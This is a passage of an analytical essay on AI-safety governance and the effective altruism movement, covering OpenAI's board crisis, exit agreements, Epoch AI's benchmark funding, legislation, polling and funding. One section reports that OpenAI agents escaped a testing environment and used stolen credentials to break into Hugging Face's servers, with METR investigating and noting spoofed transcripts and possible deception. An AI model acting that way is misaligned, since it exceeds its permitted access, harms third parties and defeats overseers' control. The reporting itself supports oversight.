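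The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had moved fast, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

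WilmerHale also found that the decision arose from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the crisis, later relied on this finding to reject Toner and McCauley's account of events. But Toner had complained that Altman misled the board, and directors who can't believe the chief executive can't oversee safety either. OpenAI did not publish the report, so outsiders received only a summary, as with Mintz's investigation of Effective Ventures (OODA Loop, 2024).

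OpenAI tightened its policy on conflicts of interest, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created new board committees. It also elected three directors with experience of running large organisations, and Effective Ventures had made much the same change to its own boards. Insiders at both organisations had not handled crises well, so choosing experienced managers made sense, but none of OpenAI's three new directors came from AI safety research. Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI safety, joined the board in August 2024.

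### Blaming effective altruism

Commentators blamed effective altruism for the firing before anyone outside the board knew why the board had acted. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) collected some of the accusations three days later. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow AI down.) The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* traced the board's worries about safety to effective altruism's influence in Silicon Valley.

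OpenAI had made the suspicion worse with another easily disproved denial. Shortly before the firing, its spokesman told a reporter that none of its board members were effective altruists. The Daily Beast and others quickly pointed out that McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity, and that she and Toner both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The case against the movement was still weak. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* responded to a Semafor article that had described D'Angelo as also having "deep ties" to effective altruism. Toner's name appeared 87 times on the movement's forum and McCauley's 24 times, while D'Angelo's did not appear at all. Long-standing members told Obsolete they didn't consider him one of them. Half of the directors who fired Altman were senior executives of multibillion-dollar companies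 they had co-founded, so the movement's inexperience can't easily explain the mistakes.

Obsolete also noted the irony that the movement, already faulted for ignoring warnings about Bankman-Fried, was blamed again when, in November 2023, two directors close to it acted against a powerful founder they distrusted. The directors deserve criticism for offering staff and investors almost no evidence, but that was a failure of four people, and it doesn't show that they were wrong about Altman.

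### Departures and exit papers

Safety researchers at OpenAI could still try to influence the company through their work. In 2023 the company had set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that disagreements with OpenAI's leaders over priorities had reached breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

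Fortune (2024) named Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner among those who had already left. OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund, for leaking information. Leike and Saunders publicly gave their reasons for leaving. Saunders told a Senate hearing that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about very capable AI on its own.

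Then the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or even mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Altman's response, in which he apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then obtained documents that Altman and other executives had signed, which Gizmodo took as evidence that he had known.

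OpenAI backed down within about a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had promised not to cancel anyone's earned shares and had removed non-disparagement clauses from its exit papers. It also reported that OpenAI had released former staff from existing clauses, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them.

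This scandal involved the company's own conduct, and OpenAI fixed the clause that caused it. But the timing hurt the governance reforms of two months earlier, which included a hotline for employees to take complaints to the board. The hotline did not help former employees who thought the board had failed and wanted to tell the public, and the exit papers had targeted those people.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter asked companies not to enforce agreements that barred criticism about risk, and not to punish critics through their shares. It also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Whistleblower Network News links the letter to the discovery of the exit terms. The letter's first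 demand describes those terms almost exactly, and its cause is clearer than that of most other changes in this period.

Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), cited both the exit terms and the employees' letter when they questioned Altman about safety and the treatment of staff.

### Critics outside the company

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's change from a nonprofit into a profit-driven business. They accused OpenAI of abandoning the mission that had attracted them to it, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Less than two weeks later, a group that included former staff and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell published a letter against the plan and sent it to the nonprofit's board, according to Fortune.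 In June two watchdog groups compiled a dossier on the company's leadership and safety culture (Nolan, 2025).

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The company had overcome its own directors in five days, but it negotiated with the attorneys general because they could block its restructuring.

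OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven of its nonprofit critics, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In August 2025 it subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees that had criticised the restructuring and worked on SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI wanted all of Calvin's private communications about the bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

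OpenAI responded that Musk, who owned a rival AI company, might be paying for the criticism. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had supported Musk in court and hadn't fully disclosed its funding. He called the subpoenas a normal part of litigation. The Decoder reported that he also said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 but had only sent comments on "harmonization" with other standards. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard that critics kept avoiding questions about who paid them.

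It was fair for OpenAI to ask whether Musk funded Encode, since Encode had filed a brief that backed some of his arguments. But Encode said it had no money from Musk, and OpenAI didn't need every private message about a state bill to settle the question. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Encode refused to hand anything over, and by October OpenAI had not pursued the matter.

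The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed at the end of September 2025. Calvin had kept quiet about them until then to keep attention on the bill, and he called the period the most stressful of his working life. Other small groups may have decided that criticising OpenAI wasn't worth the risk, though nobody has counted such cases.

### A sponsor that contributors didn't know about

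As trust in AI companies fell, the independent evaluators that test their models or investigate incidents became more important, but one of these evaluators had already damaged its reputation.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures progress in AI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which the best models scored less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 a contractor complained on LessWrong that nobody had told the contributing mathematicians about the funding. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, according to The Decoder.

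Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the full arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly and received it only just before the o3 announcement. But the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them systematically.

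Nobody could rule out that OpenAI had cheated, because a company that has the answers can train a model on them by accident or on purpose. Epoch's secrecy doesn't show that OpenAI did so. If a model scores 25% on the problems whose answers its developer holds and close to zero on the withheld set, something is wrong. But the withheld set has only 50 problems, so a model whose true ability is 25% would typically score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on it by chance, and only a large discrepancy would stand out. Epoch was still finalising the set in January, after o3's result had made headlines.

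Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements from the start. It said it was making these changes in response to the complaints. It continued to work for OpenAI, and now lists its engagements with companies, including an audit of FrontierMath's data and a further project for OpenAI in 2026, as well as work for Google DeepMind and xAI. It says it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also discloses that it invests in semiconductor and AI shares.

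This reforms governance without scaling back the work. Disclosing who paid for a benchmark lets readers give its results less weight, and some benchmarks might never be built without company money. But disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to please a paying customer.

An evaluator that refused all industry money would depend on one funder even more than Epoch does. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That total is about 96% of the donations for which Epoch publishes an amount. Epoch also receives small gifts and payments from companies, which these figures leave out.

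### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, to investigate the agents' behaviour.

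Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR's policy of not accepting money from AI companies for its evaluations predated Epoch's trouble.

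Unlike Epoch at first, METR stated the terms of the work at the top of its report. OpenAI decided who came in and could redact text, and three people had six days to study a very large record. Part of that record was unreliable, since 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Some readers objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while controlling access to it, and wanted investigators with the powers of US plane-crash investigators. Others may notice that the investigators came from the same small network as the rest of the field, since Cotra used to advise Open Philanthropy on AI grants.

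After the July incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wanted to know, among other things, whether agents had tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. The call was also a response to the limits of what METR's own staff could do in six days, since METR thought a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

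### Three researchers lose their jobs

Weeks after METR's report, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October and mentioned reports that some material might have reached an outside safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

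The researchers disagreed. Korbak said talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had objected to how he did it but gave him no further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

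Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing work that a manager assigned. OpenAI hasn't said what the three shared or which rule forbade it, so outsiders can't judge between the accounts.

Whoever is right, an employee who can't tell why three colleagues were fired will probably say less to METR, just as Open Philanthropy's grantmakers avoided doubtful proposals when they couldn't ask the donors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described the firings as part of a dispute over how staff may work with evaluators. OpenAI could settle much of that dispute by publishing clear rules on what staff may share.

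### From persuasion to law

Toner and McCauley joined OpenAI's board hoping that its structure could be a model for others, and were among the first insiders to say publicly that they had changed their minds. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024), they concluded from their experience that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Toner also called for audits of leading AI companies and for incident reporting like that used after plane crashes.

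Saunders asked the Senate for mandatory transparency and an independent oversight body. He endorsed a framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published in September 2023, two months before the board fired Altman.

By December 2026 several such measures were law or official policy. The provisions below come from the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026):

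| Measure | Start | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
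| White House commitments | End of 2026 | Six companies promise internal safety teams and outside auditors |

Most of these ideas are older than the shocks. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first safety framework and California state senator Scott Wiener outlined an AI safety bill. Newsom vetoed Wiener's first full bill, SB 1047, a year later, and SB 53 was its narrower successor. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in the month that OpenAI revealed the break-in, so legislators had almost certainly written it earlier.

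After OpenAI's scandals, supporters of these proposals could cite first-hand accounts from Leike, Saunders and Toner, rather than relying only on outside advocates' predictions that companies would neglect safety. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote publicly in support of the bill and explained why they no longer trusted their former employer. It is not known how many votes such accounts changed.

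The White House commitments are harder to explain. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed them on 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and in a year when the administration was attacking effective altruism. The break-in may have made the companies and the administration more willing to agree, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish that. The companies must hire auditors by 31 December, a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due, so the first auditors will start without those standards.

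People who care about catastrophic risk kept trying to influence AI companies from inside. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and METR's inquiry depended on OpenAI employees who were willing to explain what they saw. Law and outside checks work better when insiders can speak safely, so whistleblower protection may matter more than the published frameworks. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, although the Right to Warn letter had asked for a channel to an independent organisation in 2024.

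## The US government's campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from harm that AI was already doing. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

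Conservative journalists also investigated effective altruism. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner investigated a nonprofit linked to the movement that had placed fellows in government offices, and then a donor-funded fellowship for journalists. The following May, the New York Post published an investigation, *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* (2026).

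David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and used to be his AI czar, called these organisations the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argued that they were pushing for rules that could leave the United States behind its competitors (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

### A summer of warnings

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a revised version of another AI bill. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

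In early September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic because he thought the AI companies were gambling with human survival. More than 100 million people read his post within a day, according to *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also called for slower development.

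Trump replied on 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". Around the same time, an X account belonging to the Defense Department's research and engineering office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, who runs that office, told Fox News that the movement's ideology was "pretty dystopian". On 16 September, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist, with a caption saying the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the posts as part of a wider pro-AI meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

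The following week a memo circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House. Some later coverage called it a White House memo. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". He named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people behind the network, and described their ties to it as "The Anthropic knot". He also mentioned Bankman-Fried, but not in connection with his complaints about abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds.

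Trump said he opposed a slowdown because China would catch up. That is a serious objection, since the country might lose its lead without making anyone safer if only American companies paused. But the objection doesn't depend on effective altruism, so it doesn't explain why officials chose to attack a philosophy.

The campaign arose partly because the movement's politics made it an easy target. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of members leaned left, and notes that some had argued for open borders. The campaign also had a personal element. A senior official told Axios that when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, the White House advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird".

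### The critics' best arguments

The better critics' most persuasive point is that one network of donors can make a single opinion sound like many, which can happen without a conspiracy.

Suppose a congressional aide thinks there is a 20% chance that a proposed AI law is necessary, or odds of 1 to 4. A policy fellow, a think-tank researcher, a journalist and a former AI company employee then each tell her they favour it. One such conversation would double her odds. If the four reached their views independently, her odds should rise to 16 to 4, or 80%. If all four were repeating one person's judgement, only the first conversation should count, raising her odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Real cases fall in between. A funder who supports people because they already agree makes the view seem more common among experts than it is, without changing anyone's mind.

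Wang (2026) applied this suspicion to the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication. Two nonprofits had helped organise the letter: Encode, the small policy group that OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, and Guidelight AI Standards, led by Page Hedley and Steven Adler. Wang traced both groups to effective altruism through donors, former jobs and political gifts, and concluded that the movement had used the break-in, the letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence.

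Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects the movement's fears, made a similar case about Coxon. News coverage had presented Coxon as a programmer who became alarmed by his own work. Goertzel wrote that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon had received $20,159 from a Good Ventures scholarship programme. Goertzel added that 80,000 Hours had long advised young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. In his view, Coxon already held his beliefs when he took the job, and the public should have been told.

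A third argument is about power. Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many friends in the rationalist community, includes in the "EA formation" anyone shaped by its ideas, even people who would deny belonging to it. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) argues that these people are good at putting a number on their uncertainty, such as 60% instead of 80%, but poor at doubting the framework that produced the number. They seldom ask whether another tradition might see something their method can't represent, or who gave them the right to set priorities. This would matter little in a school of philosophy, but effective altruism exists to redirect careers, institutions and money, and nobody elected the people doing this.

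Rao's argument is harder to answer than Wang's because disclosing grants wouldn't address it. It is also harder to test, because the group's boundaries are so loose that almost anyone who worries about AI could count as a member. The obvious remedy would be more funders with different assumptions, which Moskovitz and Habryka had also wanted.

### Which links were public

Wang and Goertzel give sources for most of their claims, so it is possible to check how well hidden the links were:

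| Link | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|
| Encode and Guidelight helped with the letter | The letter's own website |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Encode | Encode's website |
| Hedley's ties to effective altruism | His Forum account, opened in 2015, and a 2016 conference talk |
| Hedley's job at Longview Philanthropy | His LinkedIn page |
| Adler's gift to a political committee | Federal election records |
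| Anthropic's money for the group that mainly funds that committee | Anthropic's own announcement |
| Coxon's scholarship | A research group's reading of Good Ventures' filings |

Almost everything was public, and most of it came from the people Wang accused of secrecy. Some of the links are also weak. Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but Hedley worked there from 2024 to 2025, long after the fund had closed. Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, but it promotes technological progress and is an unlikely place to plan a slowdown. Lieu and Obernolte had both accepted donations from Anthropic, but large companies usually give to politicians in both parties.

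Coxon's scholarship is the critics' best example. Goertzel called the exact figure "online gossip", because records naming the recipients no longer seemed to be public. But a modest scholarship four years earlier is poor evidence that anyone planned Coxon's resignation. He also gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving two months before they would have vested, which makes a planned resignation less likely. Goertzel conceded that Coxon's fears seemed sincere.

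The movement's defenders can fairly say that all kinds of advocates coordinate. Someone has to write an open letter, build its website and collect signatures, and the 1,300 signatories were free to refuse. Foundations and companies pay for fellows in Congress on many subjects. The New York Post's word "embedded" implies that somebody placed the journalists in their jobs, but the Post's best-known example, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, asked readers for donations in his own column.

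Making a link public doesn't fully solve the problem, because a congressional aide won't search election records and LinkedIn before each meeting and can still be misled. Fellows, journalists and departing engineers could have disclosed their funding in a sentence, which would have left critics much less to reveal. Epoch AI now promises to disclose its funding from the start.

### What the public thought

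Officials attacked a fear that most Americans shared. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That total includes 17% who thought it "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. The total was 70% among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% among Trump's. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

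Two later polls found similar concern, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an Associated Press report by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*:

| Poll | Date | Concern | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 48% would pause development, 31% would continue |
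| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | 73% worried about a threat to human survival | 86% supported independent safety standards |
| AP-NORC | Released 8 October | 64% thought AI was developing too fast | About 80% said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control |

The Politico figure doesn't show that worry had grown since the campaign began, as Forlini suggests, because the interviews ended on 15 September, when the campaign had barely started. The polls also asked different questions, so the difference between 63% and 73% isn't a trend. But they show that three weeks of official mockery hadn't made the concern unpopular. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

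People who worry about AI don't necessarily support effective altruism. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, replied to the Defense Department in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026), which cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it. But those people were probably not typical of the public. Earlier polling had found that few Americans really knew the term, so the rest could now hear of it first from Trump's supporters.

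Effective altruism also had critics on the left. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thought the movement's excesses far worse than its gloom about AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that it gave Silicon Valley's rich a justification for hoarding wealth. An organisation that worked hard to convince conservatives that it wasn't an enemy of American industry would confirm these writers' suspicions.

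### Who answered and who kept quiet

After FTX failed, legal advice kept many of the movement's leaders from speaking about it for more than a year. In 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) chose to explain itself. Its media relations manager told members that the communications team was taking the attacks seriously. In an AFP report published by eNCA, its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, said, "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes."

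The policy predated the attacks. In March 2025, *Stewardship* (Robinson and Howie, 2025) made improving the movement's brand one of the four parts of CEA's strategy. Speaking openly was also easier in 2026 than after FTX collapsed, because Trump's officials, unlike FTX's creditors, couldn't use a careless sentence to claim millions of dollars. The change therefore doesn't prove that CEA would speak openly if it faced another crisis like FTX.

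That autumn Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist projects, hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of FTX's sister firm Alameda Research, who had pleaded guilty to fraud. Robinson publicly criticised the decision, writing that he believed in second chances but that a recent conviction for financial fraud would rule someone out of a finance job at CEA "regardless of any reputational considerations". He added that CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform at its events for the foreseeable future.

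A rule against putting someone with a recent fraud conviction near donors' money is governance reform because it addresses the original harm. If he had objected to Ellison attending a conference, that would have been reputational hedging. Still, he was criticising another organisation's choice, which is easier than explaining one's own. When he apologised for CEA's poor handling of a sexual harassment case, he admitted serious mistakes but said the law limited what he could share and which questions he could answer. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) used Ellison's hiring to illustrate its charge that the movement's generosity extended only to other effective altruists.

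Members of the movement disagreed about how publicly to respond. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a Forum discussion, Geoffrey Miller called the campaign the worst publicity crisis in the movement's history. Miller, a conservative, belonged to Humans First, an AI safety group that Sacks had accused of being a front for effective altruists. He wanted members to correct false claims on social media and to focus on conservative commentators who knew little about the movement and might be persuadable. Others replied that responding would make the attacks look more important, and that Trump would soon move on. One reader found that views of Wikipedia's page on effective altruism had risen much less than they did after FTX collapsed, but Miller doubted that people who were angry on X would look anything up.

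Even members who wanted a reply weren't sure who could give one. One member estimated that CEA had spent $800,000 to $900,000 on communications in 2025, about 4% of its budget, while 80,000 Hours had been spending $2 million to $3 million a year on marketing. CEA said its problem was hiring. Few AI safety organisations had staff for mass communication, though commenters named MIRI as an exception.

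Many people in AI safety stayed out of the dispute over the government's campaign. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, observed that much of the movement wasn't speaking up, and that many people working on subjects such as computer chips or cybersecurity would rather not be called "AI safety". Olvera defended effective altruism partly by distancing it from its gloomiest members, whom she called a loud minority. Dario Amodei kept insisting that he wasn't a member, and also praised the benefits of AI.

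There are few signs so far that the movement has lost money or members because of the attacks. Robinson said things were "on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York in mid-October, though conference-goers are the members least likely to have left. Coefficient Giving also made a large grant to Epoch AI that month, but measuring AI progress is a respectable subject, so the grant is weak evidence about whether the funder had become warier of advocacy.

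### Did keeping a distance help?

The attack partly tested whether the movement's caution in previous years would protect it, and the results are poor. Good Ventures had withdrawn from shrimp welfare and digital minds in 2024, but the memo still used both against the movement. Anthropic's leaders had disowned the effective altruist label, but the memo put them at the centre of the network. Critics could also bring up the decision to drop the label, as Pirate Wires (2026) had already done when it republished a July essay noting that scandals had led many effective altruists to renounce the name.

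The attacks might have been worse without this caution, for example if the movement had funded shrimp research for two more years, though nobody can know. But an opponent who wants embarrassing material needs only one old grant or forum post, so removing nine out of ten would barely slow him down. Caution works better with people who have no strong motive to look, such as ordinary donors or job applicants.

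The separation between AI safety and effective altruism may have helped AI safety more than it helped effective altruism. On 29 September, two weeks after the "Americanism" post, Trump signed the White House commitments on safety teams and outside auditors. His administration could attack effective altruism while accepting some AI safety precautions, which would have been harder if everyone had thought of the two as the same thing. But he may instead have signed because polls showed 67% disapproval of his handling of AI and the midterm elections were approaching.

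After FTX, a good account of what had happened could win back some of the lost trust. The memo's author objected to what effective altruists value and whom they might help in an election, which neither such an account nor stricter conflict-of-interest rules would address. A political attack can also turn into a legal one, whatever the target has done. *Philanthropy in the Crosshairs* (Callahan 2025) reports that in September 2025, after Trump had vowed to go after George Soros, the deputy attorney general told federal prosecutors to investigate the Open Society Foundations, the liberal grantmaker Soros founded.

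Even an organisation with nothing to hide therefore benefits from good records and lawyers. Allies in the governing party are more useful, but Good Ventures would not fund at least some right-of-centre AI work until October 2025. Money alone won't win such allies, because Sacks treated even a conservative safety group as an effective altruist plot. Conservatives who name their donors at the outset can still argue for a law on its merits, but those whose funding comes out later will have to explain that funding instead.

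## Did the responses help or hurt work on catastrophic risk?

In the autumn of 2026, AI safety was receiving more money than ever before, even as officials mocked effective altruism. The movement's responses to its scandals may have contributed to this funding, or they may have made little difference, since other events could also explain it. ChatGPT was released less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fortune of the field's main donors shrank when Meta's share price fell and recovered when the price did, and those donors had long planned to give it away.

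### Five explanations

Each possible cause should have left different traces:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Scandal made donors cautious | Cuts to projects that look odd or carry the effective altruism label, even when donors are rich |
| FTX's money vanished | A sudden fall about the size of FTX's grants, worst for the small recipients it favoured |
| Meta's share price moved | A fall and a recovery across all of Moskovitz and Tuna's causes |
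| ChatGPT and faster AI progress | Growth in everything connected with AI, with governments and new donors joining in |
| The main donors followed their plan | Steady growth that pays little attention to events |

Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022 and nearly tripled in 2023. The fall seems to have affected funding even for causes with no link to scandal. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy tentatively planned to give GiveWell's recommended charities $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. Those plans fell through, partly because FTX collapsed, according to *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*. Having less money and more gaps to fill explains Open Philanthropy's change of plans better than fear of bad publicity does, since funding malaria nets carries little risk of that.

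Good Ventures withdrew from awkward causes in June 2024. Those cuts are the clearest effect of caution in the period, though they came to less than 5% of the foundation's annual grants. Neither Meta's share price nor ChatGPT can explain them, because Meta's shares were near a record high, AI was fashionable, and the foundation expected to keep increasing its giving.

Open Philanthropy would probably have looked for other donors to work with even if FTX had survived, although its new effort to do so looks like a lesson from FTX. It had wanted to advise other donors from the start. Moskovitz and Tuna want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and by 2024 Good Ventures was approaching the yearly spending this requires. Open Philanthropy linked the new effort to that milestone.

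ChatGPT's influence should be easiest to see in policy work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that funding for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. ChatGPT was available for only the last 13 months of that period, so some of the rise probably came before its release.

### Funding and staff, year by year

The best figures cover the field's largest funder (Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and the number of people working full time on AI safety:

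| Year | Largest funder, outsiders' count | Largest funder, own count | SFF, all causes | Full-time staff in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | – | 400 |
| 2023 | $46 million | – | $33 million | – |
| 2024 | $64 million | $168 million | $41 million | – |
| 2025 | $409 million | $351 million | $35 million | 1,100 |
| 2026 | – | Over $1 billion expected | $64 million | – |

The outsiders' figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which added up public grants. The 2025 figure comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which also reports SFF's totals. Coefficient Giving's own figures, from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), cover technical research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people).

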